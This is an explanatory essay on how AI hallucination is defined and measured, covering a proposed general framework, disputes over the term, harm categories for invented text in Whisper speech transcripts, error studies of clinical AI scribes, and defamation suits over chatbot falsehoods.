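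But the user who asked plainly still received a confident falsehood. Kim and colleagues define hallucination as confident incorrectness, yet their rule can exclude such an answer because of what the model would have said to a different prompt. The rule can also count a question as a hallucination when the model said nothing false. If a model first replies "I don't know" and then answers a paraphrase correctly, the question counts as a semantic illusion, and so as a hallucination. The labels help diagnose what a model can retrieve, which is their main purpose, but they are a poor record of what a particular user was told.

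### What a transcript claims

The framework is harder to apply to a transcript than to a summary. The reference world is clearly the recording, but it is hard to decide what counts as the transcript's claim. If a speech recogniser outputs "we moved the meeting to Friday", the claim could be that the meeting moved to Friday or that somebody in the recording spoke those words.

| Error | If the claim is what the words state | If the claim is that somebody spoke the words |
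|---|---|---|
| "Thank you" for street noise | No claim to check | False |
| An invented sentence about a meeting | Unknown, if nobody mentioned the meeting | False |
| "This guy" for "the sky" | Depends on the rest of the sentence | False |
| A spoken sentence written ten times | Nothing new | False |

On the first reading, most of the errors that speech researchers call hallucinations would not count. "Thank you", the most common text that Whisper produced for recordings without speech, states nothing true or false. A sentence repeated in a loop would not count either if the speaker said it once. Liu and colleagues define C(y) as a set, and a set holds each member only once, so nine repetitions add no claims.

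On the second reading, all these errors count as hallucinations, but so does every misheard word, as under Ji and colleagues' broad definition. An empty transcript would never count, even if the recording were an hour of conversation, because it would contain no claims.

It works better to read each stretch of a transcript as the looser claim that somebody said something that sounded like it. That claim is true of "this guy", which sounds like "the sky", and false of "thank you", because nobody said anything. This is close to the definition that Barański and colleagues gave their annotators. The framework can therefore cover speech recognition, but only after researchers have decided what counts as a hallucination and written that decision into the claims. They would still have to decide separately whether to read a loop as a claim that the speaker repeated himself.

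### Objections to the framework

Liu and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that hallucination is mainly a problem of confidence, so the remedy is to train models to decline when they are unsure. They reply with a variant of the payment form in which the button exists but the agent's representation of the page omits it. A well-calibrated agent, whose confidence matches its accuracy, would admit that it did not know how to continue. It would avoid a false statement, but the payment would still not go through. The example shows that calibration is not enough to make an agent useful. It is weaker as a reply to the objection, because by their own account an agent that admits its uncertainty has not hallucinated.

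Other researchers regard hallucination as a problem of access to information, which better search can solve. Liu and colleagues agree that search helps, which they explain as a change to the view, meaning the information available to the model. But they note that a model can still misread what it finds or fail to reconcile two documents, and that some questions, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled, have no answer to look up.

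The last objection is that each field has made progress with its own measures and remedies, without a shared definition. Liu and colleagues reply that a shared framework helps predict which remedies will carry over. Supplying documents should help with factual questions, where the reference world consists of documents, but do little for running code, where the reference world is the state of a program.

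Liu and colleagues have so far mostly used the framework to explain results that other researchers had already found. *HalluWorld* supports it better, because it lets them keep the world fixed and change only the view. GPT-4o mini hallucinated on 18.8% of questions when grid rooms were described as a list of objects, and on 39.5% when they were drawn as a map made of text characters. For the much stronger GPT-5.5, the rates were 1.1% and 3.1%. A developer who saw only an average would not know how many of the errors were due to the input format.

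That benchmark uses artificial worlds, and the framework is weakest when applied to the real one. Liu and colleagues accept that general questions have no complete reference world. They suggest a substitute fixed at a particular date, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. The evaluator then judges whether an output is consistent with the snapshot, not whether it is true. They also accept that choosing between sources can be subjective, and that benchmark designers must still decide how to divide an output into claims.

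The proposal leaves so many choices open that it is closer to a form for researchers to fill in than to a single definition. If one team used a medical guideline as its reference world and another used Wikipedia, their hallucination rates still couldn't be compared, but readers could see why. To show such differences, the form needs two more entries, one for what counts as a claim and one for how to treat unknowns.

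### Whether to keep the word

Some critics object to the word "hallucination" itself. In psychiatry, it means a vivid perceptual experience without an external stimulus, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). The paper treats the dispute over borrowing the term as more than a matter of wording.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the term "confabulation". The generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines confabulation as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. A footnote mentions commenters' concern that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines.

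"Confabulation" hardly avoids that problem, since it is a clinical term for the false accounts that people with damaged memories give without meaning to deceive. NIST's definition of the term doesn't settle what to count either. It also includes output that departs from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts the system's earlier statements, so it covers much the same mixture of errors as "hallucination" does.

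*Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023), a post on a University of Nevada, Las Vegas website, gives two further reasons for replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation". It argues that a language model's false statements come from statistical relationships among words, not from misperceiving the user's prompt, and that "hallucination" stigmatises people who have hallucinations. The first reason is persuasive for a chatbot that invents a birthday, but much less so for a speech recogniser that transcribes street noise as "thank you", an error that closely resembles hearing voices. The second is a fair concern, but "confabulation" would instead associate AI errors with people who have dementia or alcohol-related memory loss.

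A group of philosophers prefers the word "bullshit", meaning speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. Their *Scientific American* article, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, restates for general readers a case they made in a journal in 2024. They argue that ChatGPT produces convincing humanlike text without trying to describe the world, and that the words people use for its errors affect how the public understands the technology. "Hallucination" suggests that something has gone wrong only when the output is false, but on their account the chatbot is bullshitting even when its output is true.

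Calling every output a hallucination, on the grounds that models are indifferent to truth, is a useful warning to anyone who would trust a chatbot because its last answer was right. But it makes the word useless for measuring errors, because correct outputs would count too. Indifference to truth also describes some models better than others. If a developer rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones in training, the model's output depends partly on what is true, even if the model doesn't care about truth as a person would.

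Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit when they make factual errors, and that none of these metaphors helps anyone understand the errors.

Researchers are divided. Venkit and colleagues audited the use of the term in 2024 and asked researchers for their views. Kim and colleagues report that about 40% of those researchers preferred "fabrication", one of the two words that NIST's commenters objected to. The share of papers that define "hallucination" had fallen steadily since 2021.

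Liu and colleagues reply that the term is now entrenched and that banning or replacing it is unrealistic. They are probably right, since NIST has to mention "hallucinations" to explain "confabulation" to its readers. Entrenchment makes a change unlikely, but it does not answer the complaints about stigma and misunderstanding. A new word would not have a settled meaning either. NIST uses "confabulation" for the whole range of errors, whereas Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term and use "confabulation" only for confident errors that persist however the question is rephrased.

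## First-order and second-order harms in speech transcripts

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) is the best-known attempt to sort invented text in speech transcripts by the harm it could do. It separates first-order threats, where the text is threatening in itself, from second-order threats, where the text mainly confuses. Papers on speech recognition often cite its finding that 38% of Whisper's hallucinations "include explicit harms".

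### Two runs of the same recordings

The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group without it. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Interviewers asked participants to talk about their lives, retell fairy tales or describe a series of pictures. Koenecke and colleagues took nearly 40 hours of American speech from 437 people and cut it into 13,140 segments, each roughly a sentence long. Speakers with aphasia supplied 5,335 of the segments and the control group 7,805.

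The researchers ran every segment through OpenAI's Whisper service twice, once in April 2023 and once in early May. They expected hallucinations to differ between the two runs. One speaker, for example, said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The April transcript began "Take the bread and add butter", then described combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl. The May transcript began with the same words but continued with two or three sticks to dip in egg wash.

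A program picked out segments whose two transcripts differed by more than one word or word fragment and were longer than the reference transcript. The researchers then checked these segments by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187.

This method undercounts hallucinations, as they acknowledge, because it misses any that come out the same both times. It probably misses stock phrases more often than invented stories. Whisper is unlikely to invent the same story twice in the same words, but it could easily repeat a phrase such as "thanks for watching", which Barański and colleagues often found when nobody was speaking.

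The length condition excludes invented text shorter than the speech it replaces, such as the "Thank you." that Atwany and colleagues found in place of "ripped ocean jumper". Koenecke and colleagues also left out text in other languages, because they would have had to check whether the speaker had switched languages.

### Nine subtypes of first-order harm

The researchers read the invented text and sorted the parts they considered harmful into nine subtypes in three categories. The percentages in the table are shares of the transcripts that contained a hallucination. Most of the examples come from the paper, but the antibiotics example comes from a plain-language summary that Koenecke and colleagues published in January 2025.

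| Category | Subtype | What the speaker was describing | What Whisper added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetuation of violence (19%) | Physical violence or death | A boy taking an umbrella | "he didn't have a terror knife so he killed a number of people" |
| | Sexual innuendo | A father climbing a tree to fetch Fluffy | "The others sat next to her and fondled her." |
| | Demographic stereotypes | A family in a truck, waving and yelling | "That was pretty, extremely barbaric." |
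| Inaccurate associations (13%) | Names or places | The size of a deck | "my suburb Caterham Avenue Chicago Lookout" |
| | Relationships | Three men who looked after the speaker | "the leader of the related units were my uncle" |
| | Health | A viral illness | "I took Hyperactivated Antibiotics" |
| False authority (8%) | Language of YouTubers or broadcasters | Cinderella's gown | "we keep watching with anticipation for a full version the next week" |
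| | Thanks to viewers or groups | Cinderella dancing with the prince | "Thank you for watching!" |
| | Websites | A ball landing near a father's lap | An instruction to visit the website of FEMA, the US disaster agency |

"Careless Whisper" proposes several ways in which each category of invented text could hurt someone. A violent sentence could distress a reader who has survived abuse. In a transcript of a trial or a prison phone call, it could count against a defendant who never said it. An invented association could put the wrong drug in a patient's notes, or the wrong relative or address, which might affect who can see those notes later. Text with false authority could mislead children who trust YouTubers, and criminals could exploit an invented web address. A spam filter might also block a speaker whose transcripts read like advertisements.

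Koenecke and colleagues describe all three categories as both allocative and representational harms, two terms from fairness research. A system causes allocative harm when it withholds an opportunity or resource from a group, and representational harm when it reinforces a group's subordination. Suppose an employer uses software to transcribe and score video interviews, and Whisper adds a violent sentence to an answer by an applicant with aphasia. If the software rejects her because of that sentence, she suffers an allocative harm. If a recruiter reads it and concludes that people with aphasia are unstable, everyone with the disorder suffers a representational harm. The researchers add that using a biased speech recogniser in hiring may violate the Americans with Disabilities Act.

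### What is left over

Invented text that fits none of the nine subtypes is a second-order harm. Koenecke and colleagues say it could confuse users but may be less directly harmful if, for example, a child reads the transcript. The mixing bowl example is in this category, as are many loops of repeated words.

Their 2025 summary describes about 60% of the hallucinations as "not first-order harmful" but still concerning because of the confusion they may cause "secondhand". It lists repetition and text in the wrong language as common signs.

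The second sign, text in the wrong language, does not fit the study well. The researchers excluded foreign-language text from their count, so it cannot be part of the 60%. The paper also includes a passage of Chinese text that the system invented, which ends with the Chinese for "thanks for watching", a phrase the researchers label as false authority. Text in the wrong language can therefore belong to either group, depending on what it says.

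### From 38% to less than half a per cent

The 187 segments produced 312 hallucinated transcripts over the two runs. The study's rates look different depending on whether one counts segments or transcripts:

| What is counted | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Segments with a hallucination in at least one run | 187 / 13,140 | 1.4% |
| Transcripts with a hallucination | 312 / 26,280 | 1.2% |
| Transcripts with a first-order harm | about 119 / 26,280 | 0.45% |

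The 1.4% figure is the share of segments, although the published paper describes it as the share of transcriptions. About one transcript in 220 contained text that the researchers considered harmful in itself. These 119 transcripts are 38% of the 312. The three categories add up to 40% because some transcripts contained more than one type of harm.

The totals also show that the same recordings tended to cause hallucinations in both runs. The two runs produced 312 hallucinated transcripts from 187 segments, so 125 segments must have caused a hallucination both times and 62 only once. The invented words varied from run to run.

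Even a low error rate per sentence can add up to a substantial risk over a whole conversation. *Psychotic Whisper*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, calculates that if 1% of segments contain a hallucination, an interview of 100 segments has a 37% chance of containing none (0.99¹⁰⁰). By the same arithmetic, if 0.45% of segments contain a first-order harm, such an interview has a 36% chance of containing at least one.

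The post's figure of 15% for the chance of a clean interview with a speaker with aphasia is slightly too low. It uses a rate of 0.019, which is actually the paper's p-value, a measure of how easily chance could produce the difference between the groups. With the correct rate of 1.7%, the figure is about 18%.

These calculations assume that hallucinations are spread evenly. One commenter on the post expected them to cluster in poor recordings, with very few in most interviews. The 125 segments that failed twice suggest he was at least partly right. Clustering would mean that fewer interviews are affected, but that each affected interview contains more hallucinations.

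The same arithmetic helps explain some alarming reports from users. Language Log quotes an Associated Press investigation in which a University of Michigan researcher found hallucinations in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings. If each segment had a 1% chance of containing a hallucination, a transcript with 160 one-sentence segments would have an 80% chance of containing at least one, so his finding is compatible with the study's low rate.

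### Speakers with aphasia

Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Koenecke and colleagues found a similar gap, 1.82% versus 1.16%, when they compared speakers of similar age, sex, race and education.

Segments from speakers with aphasia lasted twice as long on average, however (15.5 seconds against 7.8), and contained fewer words (12 against 16). The size and even the direction of the disparity depend on which of these one divides by:

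| Hallucinating segments | Aphasia | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Per 100 segments | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Per hour of recording | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Per 1,000 words spoken | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The last two rows are calculated from the study's averages. The rate per word is probably the fairest measure for a speaker trying to get a message across. If someone with aphasia needed as many words as anyone else to tell a doctor what was wrong, their transcript would be nearly twice as likely to contain invented text.

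Koenecke and colleagues suspect that pauses contribute to hallucinations. When a speaker stops, Whisper receives only background noise and may produce words for it. Stretches without a voice made up 41% of the recordings of speakers with aphasia and 15% of the control group's. Within each group, though, the share was only slightly higher in segments with hallucinations than in those without: 42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% for the control group.

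The researchers also fitted a statistical model that considers several possible causes together. By its estimates, raising the share of silence from 15% to 41% would increase the odds of a hallucination by about 28%, while ten extra words would increase them by about 75%. Pauses evidently contribute but are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

In December 2023, the researchers ran the 187 segments again. Only 12 still produced hallucinations, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. In the spring, 83% of the transcripts of these segments had contained a hallucination, so the drop to 6% was very unlikely to be due to chance. In an early version of the paper, the researchers attributed the drop to an update that made Whisper skip silences. In the published version, they attributed it to updates in general and explained that skipping silences was an optional setting, which they did not use.

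They also reran 250 random segments, and one produced a hallucination that had not appeared in the spring. In that segment, the speaker named two people and said "did", and Whisper added a question about why friends would "pair them up to go see Dorothy Maxwell".

### "Thank you for watching!" and the mixing bowl

Under this scheme, "Thank you for watching!" is a first-order harm when it follows a sentence about Cinderella, while an invented cooking instruction is second-order. For most readers, the order should be reversed. Readers will recognise the thanks as stray text in a fairy tale, but an invented step in a recipe looks like it belongs there, and they may follow it. If the step adds egg wash, the result is dangerous to someone with an egg allergy.

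The case for treating false authority as a first-order harm is stronger for web addresses. One transcript included a line directing readers to a site called SnowBibbleDog to learn more. If nobody owns such an address, a criminal could register it and wait for visitors. Thanking an audience creates no similar risk, although both count towards the same 8%. Moving the whole category to second-order would still leave the first-order share at 30% to 32%, down from 38%.

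Koenecke and colleagues' reasons for the division do not separate the two groups very well either. They say that first-order text can misrepresent the speaker, put false information into a formal record, and directly threaten readers, especially children. But an invented recipe step also misrepresents the speaker and can end up in a record. That leaves the threat to readers, but many of the proposed harms require someone else to act first, such as an employer who rejects the applicant or a fraudster who registers the address. "First-order" in this study is therefore a better description of how alarming the text is than of how directly it does harm.

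Harmless-looking text can also harm the speaker. Language Log says that an insertion like the one in the bread-and-butter example may seem innocent, but that a reader could take out-of-place remarks as a sign of psychosis or neurodegeneration. This risk is serious for people with aphasia, since doctors and therapists judge their condition partly by how they speak. A patient whose transcript jumps from a sandwich to a mixing bowl may seem more impaired than she is. By the study's definitions, that could be a representational harm, and also an allocative one if it affected her treatment.

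Some of the text in the first-order categories, however, seems harmless in context. In one transcript, Whisper added "That's my daughter" to a description of a father rescuing Fluffy from a tree. The sentence could matter in a custody hearing, but here the speaker was only retelling a picture story. The same commenter on Language Log was suspicious of counting an "inaccurate association" as an "explicit harm" without more examples.

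The researchers assigned all these categories by reading the text. They observed no outcomes, because nobody used the transcripts to treat a patient, try a defendant or hire anyone. The 38% is therefore the share of hallucinations that the researchers thought could cause harm, although the abstract's phrase "explicit harms" suggests more than that.

Later papers differ in how accurately they repeat the study's finding. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that 38% of the hallucinations "carried explicit harms". Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala write "potentially harmful or misleading statements", which is closer to what the study found.

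### "Orchestra violence"

Koenecke and colleagues consider invented quotations worse than ordinary mishearings, even when both add the same amount to the word error rate (WER). In their example of a mishearing, "orchestra violence", a reader can easily work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins", because the words sound alike and the context is musical. An invented sentence has no such clues. People may quote it as the speaker's words, and the researchers argue that reading it can permanently change their impression of the speaker.

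This is a good reason to look beyond WER, but its strength depends on whether readers can spot the error, and some inventions are easier to spot than some mishearings. The invented knife attack breaks off into a jumble of Latin and Cyrillic letters, and another transcript includes thanks to viewers and "Electric Unicorn". Wang and colleagues say that reviewers can recognise and filter out most hallucinations. That only helps if somebody reviews the transcript, and more fluent inventions, such as the antibiotics, would be harder to catch without the recording.

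A mishearing can be dangerous and still go unnoticed. In the bread-and-butter example, the speaker said "peanut butter", but both transcripts have "add butter". Koenecke and colleagues mention only the change from "pick" to "take", which they call a minor transcription issue. If the speaker had been telling a doctor what she ate before an allergic reaction, the missing "peanut" would matter far more than the invented mixing bowl. But the study classifies only hallucinations, so it counts the lost word as neither a first-order nor a second-order harm. A developer who wanted to catch dangerous errors would need to check for ordinary substitutions and omissions as well as inventions.

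### Later audits

The same five researchers reported a second audit in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026). They tested six commercial recognisers on 6,185 longer segments from AphasiaBank. They collected the transcripts in October 2023, before the December retest, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

The researchers used several automatic measures, rather than a comparison of two runs, to select the 1,198 recordings with the most extreme scores, and checked those by hand. If a transcript looked invented, they listened to the recording to check that no similar sound could explain the words. They found 56 recordings with hallucinations, all in Whisper's transcripts. They give the resulting rate of 0.9% as a minimum because they did not check every transcript.

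Speakers with aphasia accounted for 53 of the 56, or 1.2% of their segments, compared with 0.16% of the control group's. Whisper hallucinated about once per hour of speech from people with aphasia and about once every twelve hours for the control group, so the gap does not reverse when measured by the hour. The exact ratio is uncertain because the control group had only three cases, but the disparity is much clearer than in the first study.

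The kinds of invented text had changed too:

| Invented text | Recordings |
|---|---|
| Languages other than English | 35 |
| YouTube captions or website text | 16 |
| Repeated phrases | 4 |
| Plausible continuations of what the speaker said | 2 |

The numbers add up to 57, presumably because one recording counts twice. What the first study called false authority appears in 29% of these recordings, compared with 8% in that study. If foreign languages are left out, as they were in the first study, the share is about three-quarters. Violence, the first study's largest category, is not listed separately.

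One likely reason is that comparing two runs tends to miss stock phrases that come out the same each time, a weakness the second audit did not have. OpenAI may also have changed Whisper between May and October, and 56 cases is a small sample. Whatever the reason, the first study's proportions are unlikely to hold for Whisper in general, and 38% is not a reliable estimate of the share of harmful hallucinations for any recogniser whose own output has not been checked.

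The second audit also uses the three harm categories to find hallucinations, whereas the first study used them to measure how harmful known hallucinations were. Mei and colleagues list violence, inaccurate association and false authority among the traits that suggest a passage is a hallucination, alongside irrelevant words, repetition and a change of language. This could bias a count towards striking text, because a bland hallucination has fewer of these traits for a checker to notice.

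In February 2024, the same team tried to provoke hallucinations by altering 241 recordings in seven ways. They found 150 hallucinations in 1,928 transcripts (7.8%). Adding constant noise and cutting the recording off early raised the rate significantly, but adding ten seconds of silence at the start did not. This is weak evidence that silence alone doesn't cause Whisper to hallucinate, although pauses in the middle of a sentence may differ. Speakers with aphasia had more hallucinations than the control group (85 versus 65), but the difference was not statistically significant under any of the alterations.

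When recordings ended early, Whisper added a word or two, apparently to complete the sentence. Under the first study's definitions, most of these additions would probably be second-order, because they contain no violence, false names or web addresses. They may also be the hardest hallucinations for a reader to notice. If a patient breaks off after "I stopped taking my", any medicine Whisper adds will look like something she said.

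Mei and colleagues also showed examples from the first study to a small group of people with aphasia, who all said that hallucinations concerned them. This is evidence that the people most affected take the problem seriously, but it does not show which fabrications they would find most harmful.

### Beyond Whisper

In the first study, Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. They found no comparable hallucinations and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those segments because Whisper had failed on them, which favoured the other companies. A fairer test would also have included segments on which the other systems did badly.

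Later evidence contradicts the conclusion that the problem is confined to OpenAI, though it uses a broader definition of hallucination than the first study. Barański and colleagues tested seven recognisers on HALAS, a collection of difficult business recordings, and all seven hallucinated. Three Nvidia systems hallucinated in 30% to 34% of the recordings, compared with 24% for OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 and 44% for the older Whisper large-v2, the highest rate.

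Few later studies have kept the nine subtypes. Barański and colleagues grade hallucinations as minor, moderate or severe according to how far they change the meaning. *Lost in Speech* (2026) uses a similar scale of mild, moderate and severe, and separately records whether a hallucination contradicts a fact, fabricates one or conflicts with the context. "Thank you for watching!" would probably be minor on a scale based on change in meaning, but the first study counts it as a first-order harm.

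Unlike a severity scale, the themes still help a developer know what to look for. For instance, a company could block invented web addresses with a simple filter but would need a very different check for invented medicines.

The choice between these approaches is more urgent in medical transcription. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, reported for the Associated Press that hospitals were still using Whisper-based tools despite the warnings. (Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*.) According to Mei and colleagues, the AP reporting found that one such tool, Nabla, had transcribed more than seven million medical visits.

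In the PBS interview *What to know about an AI transcription tool that hallucinates medical interactions*, Burke gave an example in which Whisper inserted "kill me" into a simple sentence about someone helping the speaker with a shirt. A psychiatrist who read those words in a patient's notes might reasonably treat them as a sign of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI told PBS that it took the issue seriously and was working to improve.

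Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, call for regular audits of AI systems that write medical notes, similar to the monitoring of products already on the market. They argue that the risks fall disproportionately on certain patients, including those with speech disorders or psychiatric illness. The distinction between first-order and second-order text is especially unreliable for these patients, because a clinician may read meaning into any odd remark.

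## Whether harm is judged by the words or by what follows from them

An ordinary remark can do harm. "No known allergies" is one of the most common phrases in a medical record, but if the patient has just told her doctor that she is allergic to prawns, recording it could put her in hospital. An evaluator who asks what a nurse would do after reading the phrase would catch the danger, which a search for alarming words would miss.

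Grading errors by content, as Koenecke and colleagues did with their first-order categories, requires little knowledge of how people will use the text. A developer can search a million transcripts overnight for violent sentences or invented web addresses and fix the system before anyone gets hurt. Developers who use the same categories can also compare their results.

Judging harm by its consequences takes more knowledge than judging it by the words alone. An invented dose of a blood thinner is harmless in the subtitles of a hospital drama but could kill someone in a discharge letter. The evaluator has to know who will read the text, what they will use it for and whether they are likely to spot the mistake. In medicine, doctors can supply much of that knowledge.

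### How doctors grade the errors in a note

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors grade medical notes generated from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They tried 18 set-ups, nearly all using GPT-4, on 25 consultations each, producing 450 notes. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

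The doctors marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. They marked a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor otherwise.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
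| Errors found | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors as a share of errors | 44% | 16.7% |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The last row is calculated from the others. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true of individual errors, but omissions were so much more common that the notes contained 3.4 major omissions for every major hallucination.

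These totals combine very different set-ups. In one, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This set-up alone produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations, even though the extra step seems like a sensible precaution.

Two of the researchers then scored the risk from the major errors, using a method adapted from the certification of medical devices. The method combines how often an error occurs with how much harm it could do, rated on a scale from a brief upset for one patient to several deaths. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product they were improving, so scores from outsiders would be more convincing.

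Their comparison with human note-takers also favours the model. They compared only the major errors in their best set-ups with an earlier count of all errors in human notes, which found one error and four omissions per note. With minor omissions included, one of those set-ups left out 84 relevant sentences in 25 notes, or 3.4 per note. When the researchers had clinicians write notes from transcripts, the clinicians omitted less than the model but made slightly more unsupported statements.

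The severity grades are still predictions, because the consultations were mock and no treatment followed from the notes. The definition of a major error also assumes that nobody corrects the error. The doctors were better placed to judge severity than someone sorting text by theme, because they had read the whole consultation and knew what a colleague might do with the note.

### What a note leaves out

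A hospital that asks a supplier for a hallucination rate will usually get a figure that ignores omissions, although *Beyond human ears*, an article on the risks of AI scribes, mentions clinical studies that count them as hallucinations. (An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note.)

One of Asgari and colleagues' set-ups produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and another produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. A buyer who counted only major hallucinations would choose the first set-up, even though it made eleven major errors and the second made two.

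An omission is also harder to notice. A doctor who reads "the patient has stopped taking her tablets" can ask herself whether the patient said so. If the note leaves out the patient's chest pain, nothing in it prompts her to check, and she has to remember the pain herself. A filter that checks only the note cannot grade an omission by its content, because that content is not in the note.

Some omissions are necessary. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that a transcript should leave nothing out, whereas writing a clinical record involves judging what one can safely omit. Only somebody who knows the purpose of the note can tell a good omission from a bad one, so omissions are a strong argument for grading errors by their consequences.

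Omissions are common in most studies of AI scribes. All six products in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* left out words or information at least once. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, omissions made up a much larger share of the errors than wrong or added material did. Longer notes tended to have fewer errors overall but more additions, so a hospital that insisted on as few additions as possible might get short notes that leave out more.

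The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. Of 2,160 items, the scribe recorded 36 incorrectly and omitted 10. One incorrect entry recorded an allergy to prawns as "nil known".

Evidence from working clinics is weaker because it relies heavily on the doctors who use the scribes. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a prospective study of one medical group, clinicians checked a random sample of their own notes. They reported that hallucinations and omissions were infrequent, and considered the scribe safe as long as someone reviewed every note before submitting it. A doctor who misses an error when signing a note may well miss it again in an audit, so this method probably leaves some errors undetected, especially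 omissions.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that individual errors in summaries of 100 visits had a low potential for harm on average. The average could still be low if a few errors were very dangerous and many were trivial.

### When the recording is gone

Doctors can correct a draft note from memory soon after the appointment, but anyone who doubts the note months later needs the recording. Burke and Schellmann reported in October 2024 that Nabla's Whisper-based tool erased the audio, for what its chief technology officer called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool.

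Erasing a recording makes an existing error in the note more likely to survive, so a grade based on consequences should get worse. A grade based on the words would stay the same, because the erasure adds no error to the note. If the recogniser failed to transcribe something the patient said, the audio may be the only remaining evidence of it. Clinics have good privacy reasons to delete recordings of patients, but they could limit the risk of undetected errors by keeping a random sample, with consent, long enough to check it.

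Without the audio, safety depends on the doctor's review. Nabla said that clinicians had to edit and approve each note, but that this could change. Hammond argues in *Recognizing the Risks of Speech-to-Text in Medicine and Acting on Them* that people check less as they get used to a system, until the human in the loop "is simply not paying attention". He gives no measurements, but the concern is reasonable. Christian Vogler, a deaf researcher at Gallaudet University quoted by Burke and Schellmann, points out that deaf people reading captions have no way to identify invented text.

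### A calculation with invented numbers

One can combine the error rate, the chance of missing an error and the damage it does:

expected cost = number of errors × chance that nobody notices × cost of an unnoticed error

Suppose that an AI scribe writes 10,000 notes. All the numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Absurd sentence about a knife attack | Allergy recorded as "none known" |
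|---|---|---|
| Notes with the error | 100 | 5 |
| Chance that nobody notices | 2% | 60% |
| Unnoticed errors | 2 | 3 |
| Cost of each unnoticed error | £1,000 | £20,000 |
| Expected cost | £2,000 | £60,000 |

The allergy error has thirty times the expected harm of the knife attack error, although the knife attack error is more alarming and twenty times as common. Even if every unnoticed error were equally harmful, the allergy error would do more harm in total, because three cases would go unnoticed instead of two.

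The result depends heavily on the chance that nobody notices the error. If doctors caught the allergy error as reliably as the knife attack, each would have an expected cost of £2,000. Keeping the recordings would save £30,000 over the 10,000 notes if it cut the chance of missing an allergy error from 60% to 30%.

The formula leaves out the cost of errors that people notice. A patient who reads about a knife attack in her notes may be distressed even though she knows it never happened, and a doctor has to spend time removing the error. But with these numbers, the ranking would reverse only if every noticed error cost more than about £600.

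### An accusation that its reader did not believe

Defamation cases raise a similar question. A journalist, Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrongly included an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and within 90 minutes he confirmed that the accusation was false.

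This hallucination is very harmful if judged by its words, which link a named person to a serious crime, but it had almost no effect. Walters still sued OpenAI, in what Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes as apparently the first lawsuit to allege defamation by a chatbot.

In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against Walters on three grounds, which Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) sets out with long quotations:

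- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated warnings and knew that ChatGPT could invent things, would not have taken the output as fact without checking it. Riehl did not believe it either.
- **Fault.** Walters did not show that OpenAI had been negligent. As a public figure, he also had to show "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The court held that knowing a product can make mistakes is not negligence in itself, because otherwise a developer would be liable for every mistake, however careful it had been.
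- **Damage.** Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

The ruling gives only partial support to judging by consequences, because OpenAI would have won on the question of fault even if Riehl had believed the accusation. It also shows how much the outcome can depend on luck, since a less sceptical journalist might have published the accusation.

Readers allegedly believed a false statement in one of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The overview said that Minnesota's attorney general had sued Wolf River Electric, a solar company, for deceptive practices. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, customers then cancelled contracts, and the company is seeking more than $100 million. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that the company put its damages for 2024 at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had moved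 the case to federal court too late and returned it to state court, without deciding whether Google had defamed anyone.

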